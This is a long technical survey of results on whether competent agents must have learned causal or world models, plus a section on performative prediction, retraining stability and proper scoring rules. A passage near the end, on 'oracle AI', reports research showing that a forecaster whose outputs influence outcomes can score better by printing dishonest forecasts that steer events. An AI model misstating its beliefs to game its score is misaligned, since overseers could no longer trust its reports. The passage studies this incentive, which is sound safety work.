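In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan make the broader claim that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model of their environment, even under mediation. It is unclear from the abstract whether the theorem keeps, weakens or replaces the assumption about immediate effects. The theorem would fail if it dropped that assumption and kept the rest of the workshop set-up. For example, a bin with $a=0.2$ and $e=0.2$ and one with $a=0.25$ and $e=0.1$ satisfy all the other assumptions, and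 a perfect classifier makes the same choices with either. Limiting the theorem to "almost all environments" would not exclude such cases, because every bin has countless others with which the classifier makes the same choices.

In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) looks back on the NeurIPS paper and notes that how much of a causal model an observer can identify depends on the kind of task, the agent's abilities and what the observer already knows. This, too, is hard to reconcile with a theorem that the whole model can be recovered from behaviour alone.

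### Other agents and later decisions

Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the method to two agents that share a reward. The observer has optimal answers from only the first agent, so the second agent's decision is treated as an ordinary variable with a fixed policy. LearnCID then recovers the rest of the diagram, apart from the first agent's immediate effects, and the observer can use it to compute the second agent's best policy under any shift. In their example, the first agent's choices show that a signal the second agent observes is irrelevant to the reward, so the second agent can ignore it. Both workshop papers present one robust agent as enough to recover the complete model, but in the NeurIPS abstract, Ceriscioli and Mohan say only that they identify conditions under which one is enough. The second agent's policy also has to stay fixed, because if it adapted to the first agent's policy, the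 observer's questions would not all be about the same environment.

Many controllers make a series of decisions while seeing only part of their surroundings. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Ceriscioli and Mohan convert a POMDP into a causal influence diagram by taking two consecutive time steps and keeping only the reward from the later one. They treat the earlier decision as an ordinary variable, so its effects on the later step become ordinary arrows that LearnCID can find. The observer then needs to know in advance only what a decision affects within its own time step.

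Delay therefore lets the observer detect the agent's influence. Suppose the classifier must guess today whether an apple it sorted last week is rotten, and today's guess has no effect on the core. If the observer announces that last week's guess was "sound", the switch comes at $q=0.625$, which gives $a=0.2$. If the observer announces that it was "rotten", the switch comes at $q=5/6$, which gives $a+e=0.4$. The bin's effect is unchanged, but the classifier must now take it into account as a fact about the past.

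The conversion requires answers that are optimal for the later step's reward alone, so a controller that gives up some reward today for more tomorrow would need a different analysis. The rules must also stay the same over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a farm where irrigation raises soil moisture in the dry season but makes no difference in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. Two rainy days would suggest that irrigation never matters. Adding the date to the state solves this, provided the agent can also cope with announced changes of date.

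In all these tests the agent is told about the shift in advance. Ceriscioli and Mohan drop that requirement in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026). Their agent keeps a joint belief about the state of its environment and which shift has occurred, and updates it as it goes. They show that the best achievable value over a finite number of steps is still a piecewise linear and convex function of this belief, so standard planning methods still apply. The method assumes the agent already has a causal model, so the result doesn't prove that it must have one. In the AIhub interview *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli hoped that the new formulation would lead to a practical extraction algorithm. LearnCID mainly serves as part of a proof, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

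### How much of the theorem survives

One could say that the 2024 theorem still holds under mediation, or that it holds except for the agent's own immediate effects. For a robot arm, these two descriptions differ little. The immediate effect of its decision is that a motor turns, and the engineers who built the arm know how reliably that happens. LearnCID can learn everything further along, from the motor to the finished product. Adding enough intermediate variables to a diagram can often limit the unknown part to an undisputed link like this one.

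The second description is still more accurate, and the exception matters most when the question is about the immediate effect itself. If a posted waiting time changes how many customers stay, a researcher who assumes the size of that change cannot also count it among the things the agent had to learn to be competent. An agent judged by one fixed reward may choose perfectly under every announced shift and still be wrong about its own influence. Penalizing the classifier for saying "rotten" exposed that influence because the penalty changed the goal, and agents tested on many goals face such changes routinely.

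## A robot that can reach many goals in a fixed environment

Richens and colleagues introduce their theorem about agents with many goals using the example of a maintenance robot that finds a stopped machine. The robot can attempt a repair, which takes a fixed series of actions that must each have the right result, or it can look for an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how difficult the repair is and how hard it is to find an engineer. The task is mediated because the robot succeeds by changing its surroundings, but the rules of the environment stay fixed. For example, pressing a reset button in a given state restarts the machine with the same probability regardless of the robot's goal or how often it has pressed the button before.

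Richens and colleagues change the robot's goal but not its environment. Their observer, who starts out knowing none of the effects of the robot's actions, can work them out from the robot's choices.

### Depth and failure rate

The environment has a set of states and a set of actions, and $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes it from state $s$ to state $s'$. The robot always sees the current state. A sub-goal is something to achieve immediately, at the next step, or eventually, such as reaching an engineer and reporting the fault. A goal can require several sub-goals in order, and can allow alternative sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, if the repair takes eight actions, each a sub-goal, and the report is a single sub-goal, then "repair the machine or report the fault" has depth 8.

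The failure rate $\delta$ expresses regret as a fraction of the best achievable performance. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, the robot's policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$P(\psi\mid\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\psi\mid\pi').$$

If the best possible policy gets the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time.

Theorem 1 states that anyone who can query such a policy can compute an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

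$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/90}$, or about 0.075. Greater depth can make up for frequent failure. The bound is also about 0.075 for a robot that has a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 901, meaning it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy. For robots that rarely fail, the error shrinks faster as the depth $n$ grows, roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

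### Either-or goals

Suppose the reset button restarts the machine with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to infer this number from the robot's choices. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can beep first and then get at most $k$ restarts from ten presses of the button, or it can flash a light first and then get more than $k$ restarts from ten presses. The robot returns the machine to its stopped state between presses. Its first action commits it to one alternative, so the observer needs to see only that action.

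| $k$ | Probability of at most $k$ restarts | Probability of more than $k$ | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Flash |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Flash |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Beep |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Beep |

As the observer raises $k$ from zero, a perfect robot switches from flashing to beeping at $k=7$, the median number of restarts. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. The robot would have switched at the same point for any restart probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With fifty attempts it would switch at 35, which narrows the range to 0.69 to 0.71. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for pressing the button in the right state and one for the result, and the first action adds another, so fifty attempts make a goal of depth 101.

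Failures make the switching point less precise. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose an alternative that is only half as likely to succeed as the other, so with ten attempts it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. The test can also miss rare outcomes. If a press has a 1% chance of blowing a fuse, a robot facing fifty presses should bet that no fuse will blow, just as it would if the fuse could never blow. Richens and colleagues note that for any limited depth there can be low-probability transitions that a competent robot need not have learned.

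The observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and result. With 20 states, five actions and fifty attempts, this takes about 100,000 either-or goals. The proof requires the robot to have a low failure rate only on these goals, which are a tiny fraction of all goals of that depth.

The robot has to beep or flash before it has pressed the button, so it cannot find the answer by experimenting. In the 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could arise from acting and reacting without an internal representation. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot become generally competent without one. Their argument applies to robots that must do well on the first try. A robot that can attempt each goal repeatedly until it learns which alternative works could start with no knowledge of the button.

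### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained robots by letting them wander at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten robots for each length. Each robot then used a model it had built from this experience to plan. The observer saw only the robot's choices and used a simpler set of goals that compared a run of successes with a run of failures.

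After 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. After only 500 steps, it was 0.171 at depth 10 and still 0.155 at depth 600. Richens and colleagues recorded the greatest depth at which each robot kept its average failure rate to 0.04. The error fell as one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as in Theorem 1. The robots did not meet the theorem's conditions, because at every depth they failed completely on some goals.

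The errors that remained at great depth probably came from the robots' limited experience. Over 10,000 steps, a robot would try each action in each state about a hundred times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from a hundred trials gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the 0.031 the observer found. This agrees with a variant of the theorem in which the robot is competent only by the standards of its own beliefs, and the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

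The experiment is good evidence that the extraction works despite a fair number of failures. It provides little evidence about whether robots trained without an explicit model acquire one, because every robot tested had a model from the start. The argument that such training produces a model depends on the theorem.

### Goals one step ahead

At a depth of one, the bound in Theorem 1 becomes infinite. That could have been due to a weakness in the proof, so Richens and colleagues examined the case separately. Their Theorem 2 covers robots that choose perfectly whenever a goal must be achieved with the next action, but may be very bad at longer goals. Such a robot's choices put no limits on any transition probability. To prove this, they suppose that all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the robot's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

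Where the actions do differ, a one-step robot has to know which is most likely to work, but it doesn't have to know how likely. If a green button restarts the machine with probability 0.9 and a red one with probability 0.6, the robot should press the green one. It should do the same if the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01.

The apple classifier also made only one guess at a time, but an observer could infer probabilities from its guesses by varying the odds of an announced shift. Those odds gave the observer a scale to measure against, as the number $k$ does in the either-or goals. Nayebi shows that such a scale also matters for single bets. If a robot only bets on whether something will happen, its bets reveal whether the probability is above or below one half, and even perfect betting need not reveal more. If the robot can instead choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery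 with known odds, its choices do reveal the probability. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced odds and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05.

Theorem 2 therefore depends on the goals as well as on how far ahead the robot looks. Looking ahead still matters when we consider one-step predictors. A classifier or forecaster typically produces an output, receives a score and starts afresh. Even if its output changes what happens next, it never has to use that change to reach a later goal. Theorem 1 gives no reason to think that a predictor with excellent scores has learned what effects its outputs have.

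### Many goals or many environments

Richens and colleagues also compare their theorem with the 2024 result and show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. Suppose pressing the reset button sometimes leaves the machine with a hot motor and a lit warning lamp, both within the same time step. To plan for any goal, the robot needs only the probability of each combination, not whether the heat turns on the lamp or a short circuit in the lamp heats the motor. It would need to know which causes the other if it had to adapt zero-shot after being told that the bulb is gone.

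A robot that can reach many goals must therefore have learned a world model, but it may lack parts of the causal model. The world model covers more of the causal model if the robot can unscrew the bulb itself, because unscrewing is then an action with its own transition probabilities.

Nayebi examines what causal knowledge the transition probabilities contain. If choosing an action counts as an intervention from outside, they give the effect of each action. They do not determine what would have happened if the robot had acted differently on a particular occasion. For example, a lamp might light half the time whichever of two buttons the robot presses. In one machine, the buttons have no effect on the lamp. In another, the second button reverses whatever the lamp would have done after the first. If the robot presses the first button and the lamp lights, then pressing the second instead would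 have left the lamp dark in the second machine but not in the first. Both machines have the same transition probabilities, so we cannot tell which one the robot is using from its skill at reaching goals.

Yamin and colleagues add that an agent that is not told which environment it is in may remember enough to tell environments apart, but not enough for an observer to reconstruct the rules of each one. Reconstructing the rules also requires the agent's memory to contain enough information to predict how well each action would do on a set of one-step test goals.

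### Robots that randomise or cannot see

Theorem 1 assumes that the robot never randomises and always sees the state. Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* removes both assumptions. For robots that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half. A robot that knew nothing about the button could toss a coin to choose between beeping and flashing. It would succeed half the time, and the best policy's success rate is at most 1, so the robot's failure rate would be at most 0.5. Below one half, the bound on the error still falls as one over the square root of the depth, but it is looser than for a robot that does not randomise. For even odds, fifty attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.12 rather than 0.075.

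The result for robots with limited sight is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the robot. The either-or goals have no deadline, so after its first action such a robot can move at random and will eventually press the button in the right state as often as the goal requires. Its chance of success will be as high as that of a robot that can see. It only has to choose correctly between beeping and flashing, which requires knowing how likely a restart is. The evidence in Theorem 1 also comes entirely from this first choice, not from the robot's skill at getting around.

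This result depends on defining the goals in terms of the true states. The blindfolded robot can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the robot observes, and every state looked the same, the robot could be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. The result might also fail if speed were rewarded, since moving at random would no longer be the best policy.

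Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most $k$ restarts in fifty presses" covers a vast number of possible sequences, but a goal needs only two. Suppose a robot prefers trying for seven failures in a row to trying for a single success, but prefers a single success to eight failures in a row. If the robot is perfect, the probability of success must be between 0.188 and 0.203. With two-sequence goals like these, the error falls in proportion to $\log n/n$, provided the robot does not randomise and its failure rate is below one half.

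### Average regret and the report bit

Nayebi requires low regret only on average over the either-or goals, so the conclusion is weaker too. It bounds the average error over all transitions, so the robot may be badly wrong about any particular one. The bound never falls below the average regret, however deep the goals are.

In a large environment, this makes the condition on regret stricter than it looks. With 20 possible next states, the transition probabilities average 0.05. A robot that always bet on "at most $k$" would have an average regret of roughly 0.05 without knowing anything about its environment. A robot's average regret would need to be well below that to be evidence that it knows much about its environment.

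For robots that cannot see the whole state, Nayebi adds a "report bit". The robot outputs an action and, separately, one of two signals, L or R. Only the action affects the environment. To test what the robot knows, we name a series of actions and a possible result. The robot signals L if it expects the result and R if it does not, then carries out the actions. If the result has probability $p$, L is right with probability $p$ and R with probability $1-p$. Both chances depend only on $p$, which the choice of signal cannot change.

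Nayebi argues that the report bit loses no generality, since any agent could privately commit to one of two plans before acting. That holds for a private commitment, but people can read a published forecast and act on it. If the signal affected the result, L would be right with probability $p_L$ and R with probability $1-p_R$. The robot's choice would then show only whether $p_L+p_R$ was greater than one, which is the same problem the reject bin caused.

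The first action in the either-or goals serves a similar purpose to the report bit. Beeping or flashing may well change the state, but this does not affect the robot's chance of success because it has unlimited time to return to the machine.

### A model that is accurate only in parts

Real robots are better at some tasks than at others, and a single failure rate for all goals hides this. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no imperfect robot can stay within a fixed failure rate as it is given longer sequences of goals. If a robot does 99% as well as the best policy on some goal, and must achieve that goal eleven times in succession, it will do less than 90% as well as the best policy. With enough repetitions, its failure rate relative to the best policy will exceed any limit below 100%.

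Their proof covers only robots that choose their actions from the current state and the goal, and it treats each repetition of the goal as a separate task. The robots in Theorem 1 can also use their past actions, so the proof does not rule them out. The objection is still persuasive in practice, because small errors tend to accumulate over long tasks.

Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. Their goals offer a choice between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$ successes in $m$ attempts. If the robot's failure rate on these goals is at most $\delta$, and $\delta$ is below one half, the error for a transition with probability $p$ is at most

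$$\frac{1}{2(m+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

For even odds, fifty attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, this bound is 0.044, which is tighter than the 0.075 from Theorem 1. But its second term does not shrink with more attempts, so at this failure rate it never drops below 0.031. The bound from Theorem 1 drops below 0.031 at about 300 attempts.

Lu and colleagues certify a transition by checking whether its true probability is consistent with the robot's choices. The examiner must already know that probability, or estimate it well from a simulator or records. The method is therefore suitable for auditing a robot in a known environment, but of little use for learning about an unknown one. They also prove that where a robot performs badly, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An examiner therefore cannot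 tell from poor performance alone whether the robot has a wrong model or plans badly with a right one.

One illustration of the method uses a robot in a maze with 625 states, which planned its routes using a map built from limited experience. When a key and a door were placed at certified transitions, the robot generally took near-optimal routes to both. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The map was accurate in the places the first task required, and its errors elsewhere affected the robot only when a task depended on them.

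*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a limited set of actions, called affordances. An affordance is, roughly, an action that can achieve an intended effect in a given state. If an agent is very likely to have low regret on deep tasks that involve affordances, its policy contains a partial world model that covers those actions, though the agent may know nothing about what its other actions would do.

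### What the proofs need from the environment

Theorem 1 assumes that the environment is finite and stationary, and that the robot can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. All three conditions help us use the robot's first action to measure one probability.

| Condition | Where the proof uses it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Together with the next condition, it ensures that the robot eventually gets back for another attempt | The robot can wander down an endless corridor |
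| Every state reachable from every other | A failed attempt never prevents the next one, so success depends only on the probability under test | A press can destroy the machine |
| Stationary rules | Every attempt has the same chance of success, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution | The button wears out |
| Next state depends only on the current state and action | The attempts are independent, so their probabilities multiply | A restart today depends on a repair last month that the state does not record |
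| At least two actions | The first action signals which alternative the robot has chosen | The robot can only press the button |

Lu and colleagues rely on the same conditions. Cifuentes uses finiteness and reachability to show that a robot moving at random will complete all the required attempts. Nayebi's either-or goals need all five conditions, and the theorem also assumes that the choice of action sometimes matters. The tests with the report bit need fixed rules and a finite environment, but they run through a series of actions only once, so the robot never has to return to an earlier state.

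Stationarity and reachability can conflict. If the button wears out, we can keep the rules fixed by including wear in the state. But the robot can't make the button new again, so some states are then unreachable from others. The same problem arises if the people around the robot learn from its behaviour, because the robot may be unable to restore their earlier beliefs.

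## A forecaster whose forecast moves the outcome

A local newspaper prints the probability that each Friday's concert in the town hall will sell out. Readers who expect a full house buy their tickets early, so a higher forecast makes a sell-out more likely. Suppose that when the paper prints $p$, the concert sells out with probability

$$f(p)=\tfrac12+s\,(p-\tfrac12).$$

$s$ measures the forecast's influence. At $s=0$, half the concerts sell out whatever the forecast is. At $s=0.6$, a forecast of 1 raises the share to 80% and a forecast of 0 lowers it to 20%. A negative $s$ would describe readers who stay at home to avoid a crowd. Knowing $s$ means knowing a causal effect. *Performative Prediction* likewise treats the distribution map as the effect of an intervention that sets the model.

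The paper's score is its squared error, $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a sell-out and 0 otherwise. The expected loss has two parts, the chance variation in the outcome and the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability:

$$f(1-f)+(p-f)^2=\tfrac14+(1-2s)\,(p-\tfrac12)^2.$$

If $s$ is below one half, the best forecast is 1/2. If $s$ is above one half, the last term becomes negative and 1/2 is the worst forecast. An extreme forecast then makes the outcome more predictable, and this gain outweighs the loss from misstating the odds.

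Now let $s=0.6$, and suppose the paper retrains after every season, using the share of that season's concerts that sold out as its next forecast. It starts at 0.9, and 74% of concerts sell out. It then prints 0.74 the next season, 0.644 the season after, then 0.586, and its forecast converges to 1/2. Its loss rises every season, from 0.218 to 0.238 to 0.246, and approaches 0.25. A constant forecast of 0 or 1 would have a loss of only 0.20, though it would be miscalibrated. For example, if the paper printed 1 every week, one concert in five would still not sell out.

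The paper doesn't need to know $s$ to reach 1/2, because it only counts sell-outs. It would end at 1/2 for any $s$ between −1 and 1, so an observer can learn almost nothing about $s$ from its final forecast.

### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem in *Performative Prediction* depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. A distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if changing the model's parameters by some amount moves the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ times that amount. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Raising the concert forecast by 0.1 shifts $0.1s$ of probability from one outcome to the other, so here $\varepsilon=|s|$.

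Two properties of the loss also matter. Its strong convexity $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply it curves as the model changes, and its smoothness $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes with the model or the data. Retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. For squared error $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition is $|s|<1$. Each season multiplies the paper's distance from 1/2 by exactly $s$, and starting from 0.9 it comes within 0.01 after eight rounds.

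Without these conditions, retraining can fail. At $s=-1$, a forecast of 0.9 leads to sell-outs 10% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.1, which leads to sell-outs 90% of the time, and the paper alternates between the two forever. Retraining can fail even when forecasts have little influence, if the loss lacks curvature. If we score the paper by absolute error, $|p-y|$, its best forecast is 1 when a sell-out is more likely than not and 0 when it is less likely. With $s=-0.01$, retraining then alternates between 0 and 1, although no forecast moves the probability of a sell-out by more than half a percentage point.

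*Performative Prediction* also proves that stable and optimal models lie within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The two are therefore close when influence is weak. For the concert at $s=0.6$, the bound is 0.6, which is useless because every forecast is within 0.5 of 1/2.

### Stable forecasts that maximise the loss

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that this gap is more than a weakness in the bound. Under an extra condition on the distribution map, which the concert satisfies, the performative risk (the quantity that an optimal model minimises) has curvature of at least $\gamma-2\varepsilon\beta$. For the concert with positive $s$, this lower bound is $2-4s$, which is exactly the curvature of the expected loss.

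The risk is therefore guaranteed to be convex, with no misleading peaks or dips, only up to $\varepsilon=\gamma/(2\beta)$, half the limit for retraining. Between the two limits, retraining can converge reliably to the worst model available. Miller and colleagues constructed an example in which the stable model's excess loss can be arbitrarily large. For the concert, the excess loss is $(2s-1)/4$, which is 0.05 at $s=0.6$ and approaches 0.25 as $s$ approaches 1. The direction of the influence also matters. At $s=-0.6$ the forecast moves the odds as far as it does at $s=0.6$, but a forecast of 1/2 is both stable and optimal.

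To do better than 1/2, the paper has to try other forecasts. It could print 0.2 for one season and 0.8 for the next, and see 32% and then 68% of concerts sell out. The slope is $0.36/0.6=0.6$, from which it can calculate that 0 and 1 are the best forecasts. Miller and colleagues call this a two-stage approach, because the learner first estimates the distribution map and then optimises against the estimate. Alternatively, the paper could adjust its forecast slightly and keep any change that lowers its loss. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the loss from 0.248 to 0.242, and further steps lead to 1, so the paper would reach an optimal forecast without estimating $s$.

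Searching without a model takes more data than the two-stage method. To get within $\Delta$ of the lowest risk with $d$ parameters, model-free methods need on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$ samples. The two-stage method needs about $d/\Delta$ when the deployed model's only effect on the data is to add a linear term. In regression problems that Miller and colleagues simulated with strong influence, methods that aim for stability made no progress, model-free search improved slowly, and the two-stage method converged after few samples.

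*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) states that finding the optimum requires exploring the whole distribution map. That is a fair description of the search in general, but the result may contain little of what the search explored. Someone who sees a printed forecast of 1 and knows it is optimal can conclude only that $s$ is at least one half, much as the robot knew which button was better but not how well either worked.

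### Randomising between forecasts

In practice, the response to a forecast is often discontinuous. Suppose the promoter advertises the concert only when the forecast is one half or lower, and the hall always fills if the concert is advertised and never fills otherwise. Then no forecast is stable, and a newspaper that retrains on the latest season alternates between 0 and 1. Even when the response is smooth and a stable model exists, finding it can be hard. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that the problem is PPAD-complete when the model's influence is strong. That makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient method is known.

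Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both problems by letting the learner pick a model at random from a mixture. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. To find one, they use a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model on the same data. For any distribution map, the mixture of all the models the algorithm has deployed is stable to within the algorithm's average regret.

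The proof works because the algorithm's guarantee holds even against an opponent who chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast, and a crowd that reacts to the forecast is no harder to handle than such an opponent. In the promoter example, the paper that prints the forecasts only has to retrain on all its past seasons instead of just the latest one. Starting from 1/2, it prints 1/2, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. These forecasts converge to 1/2, which is also the optimal forecast in this example.

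"Regret" has a narrower meaning in that guarantee than in the theorems about robots and classifiers. It compares the forecast with alternatives on the outcomes that occurred, as if a different forecast would not have changed them. For the original concert with $s=0.6$, the two kinds of regret rank the forecasts in opposite orders.

| Forecast | Share sold out | Loss | Regret on the same outcomes | Regret against the best policy |
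|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.232 | 0.014 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0 |

A no-regret algorithm is thus competent by a standard that ignores its own influence, and it can meet that standard without knowing $s$.

A large platform may be able to replace its model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an algorithm that reduces the number of deployments needed to roughly $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted distance from stability. The algorithm repeatedly cuts down the set of candidate models, which with one parameter resembles bisection. If the newspaper forecasts 0.9 for a season and 74% of concerts sell out, it knows the forecast was too high and tries 0.45 the next season. If 47% then sell out, 0.45 was too low. Ten such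 cuts narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. Each cut depends only on whether the forecast was above or below the actual share, so the newspaper again never estimates a slope.

The method needs a loss that is convex in the model, because without convexity even stable mixtures may not exist. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when $\varepsilon\le\gamma/\beta$, the average of the models in the mixture is itself stable, so the learner does not have to randomise.

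### Forecasts that match the outcomes they shape

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces economists' debate about forecasts that affect their own outcomes to Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a public forecast can still come true, but they did not show how to find such a forecast.

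Perdomo proves that a learner can always efficiently find forecasts that are accurate for the outcomes they influence, however erratically those outcomes respond, provided that the forecasts don't also affect the features on which the learner bases them. Accuracy here means that no test in a chosen collection can distinguish the real outcomes from a second set made by tossing a coin weighted by each forecast, which is a stricter standard than getting the average right. For two-valued outcomes and squared error, forecasts that pass a suitable collection of tests are also performatively stable.

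Well-calibrated forecasts can still have the highest possible loss. In Perdomo's example, the event's true probability is 0.01 above any forecast up to 1/2 and 0.01 below any higher forecast. A forecaster that switches at random between 1/2 and a number just above it can pass every continuous test to any desired accuracy. Its loss is about 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 would have a loss of 0.01. Someone who examined its records would see excellent calibration and might conclude that the forecasts had no influence on the outcome.

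Kim and Perdomo (2023) had earlier applied similar tests to a model of how outcomes respond to every possible forecast. A learner whose model passes those tests can find the optimal forecast, but a stable forecaster does not need such a model.

### An announced change

So far the newspaper has always had time to retrain. Suppose a sponsor announces that next season it will toss a coin after each forecast appears and, on heads, buy every unsold ticket. Half the concerts are then certain to sell out, and the overall probability is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12f(p)$. A stable forecast has to equal that probability, which gives

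$$p=\frac{3-s}{4-2s}.$$

The stable forecast is 0.857 if $s=0.6$ and 0.75 if $s=0$. If $s=0.6$ but the paper believed it had no influence, it would print 0.75, and 82.5% of the concerts would sell out. An observer who sees a calibrated paper print 0.857 in its first week can solve the equation for $s$ and get 0.6. If the forecast may be off by up to 0.01, the observer can place $s$ between about 0.56 and 0.64.

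A paper that retrains would reach the same forecast without knowing $s$. It would print 0.5, then 0.75, 0.825 and 0.848, and converge to 0.857. Its readers influence the outcome just as much as before, so the necessity argument fails here because the paper retrains. The argument still applies to a forecaster that has to be right the first time, even if its readers influence the outcome.

The argument doesn't depend on the response being a straight line. If the sponsor buys the tickets with probability $m$, and the paper's forecast $p$ matches the share that sells out, then

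$$f(p)=\frac{p-m}{1-m}.$$

From each announcement, the observer learns the height of the response curve at one forecast. The observer can trace the curve from 1/2 upwards by varying $m$, and the part below 1/2 by using announcements that the promoter will sometimes hold back a seat. To stay calibrated under all these announcements without retraining, a forecaster would have to know the whole distribution map.

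An observer can also test a paper that aims for the lowest loss instead of calibration. Suppose the forecast has its usual effect with probability $r$, and otherwise a fair coin decides whether the sponsor buys the unsold tickets or the promoter holds back a seat. The expected loss is $\tfrac14+(1-2rs)(p-\tfrac12)^2$. As $r$ falls past $1/(2s)$, the best forecast jumps from an extreme to 1/2, so a paper that switches at $r=0.83$ acts as if $s=0.6$. If $s$ is below one half, the best forecast never switches, but the observer can use the sponsor's original announcement instead, because under it the best forecast rises steadily with $s$.

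The tests on the reject bin failed, but these succeed because a forecast can take any value between 0 and 1, and how far it moves after an announcement depends on the forecaster's influence.

### Scoring rules and honest forecasts

A strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives a forecaster the best expected score only if it reports the probability it believes, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when the report can affect the outcome. They were interested in "oracle AI", a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. Such a system would be less safe than it sounds if its training rewarded it for steering events.

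They call a forecast $p$ honest if the forecaster still believes it after making it. This means $f(p)=p$, where the response $f$ gives the forecaster's belief after forecasting $p$. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they found responses with influence below 1 under which the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. Under mild conditions, an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never scores best when a smooth response is drawn at random.

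The concert at $s=0.6$ is a drastic case, but a dishonest forecast can also score better when the influence is weak. Suppose $f(p)=0.3+0.2(p-0.3)$, so the only honest forecast is 0.3, with a loss of 0.21. If the newspaper prints 0.233 instead, fewer people buy early, 28.7% of concerts sell out, and the loss falls slightly, to 0.207. For squared error with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast misstates the true probability by at most $s\,|p-\tfrac12|$, and the misstatement of 0.053 here is exactly that large. In their simulations of 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

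A different scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. If the penalty for a small error is proportional to $e^{Kp}$, the paper's best forecast overstates the true probability by $s/K$. With $s=0.6$ and $K=60$, it prints 0.525, and 51.5% of the concerts sell out. But the same small error is now penalized about 22,000 times as heavily near a probability of two thirds as near one half, so training would barely correct errors at the lower end. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule this accurate must have similarly uneven penalties. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule works, because each leaves some error that grows with the forecaster's influence.

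More than one forecast may be accurate if published. In the paper's bank-run example, depositors react to a published probability that the bank will fail, and publishing 10%, 60% or 90% would make that figure the actual probability of failure. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, although the bank is nine times as likely to fail under the 90% forecast. Repeated retraining would move any initial forecast below 60% to 10%, and any above 60% to 90%.

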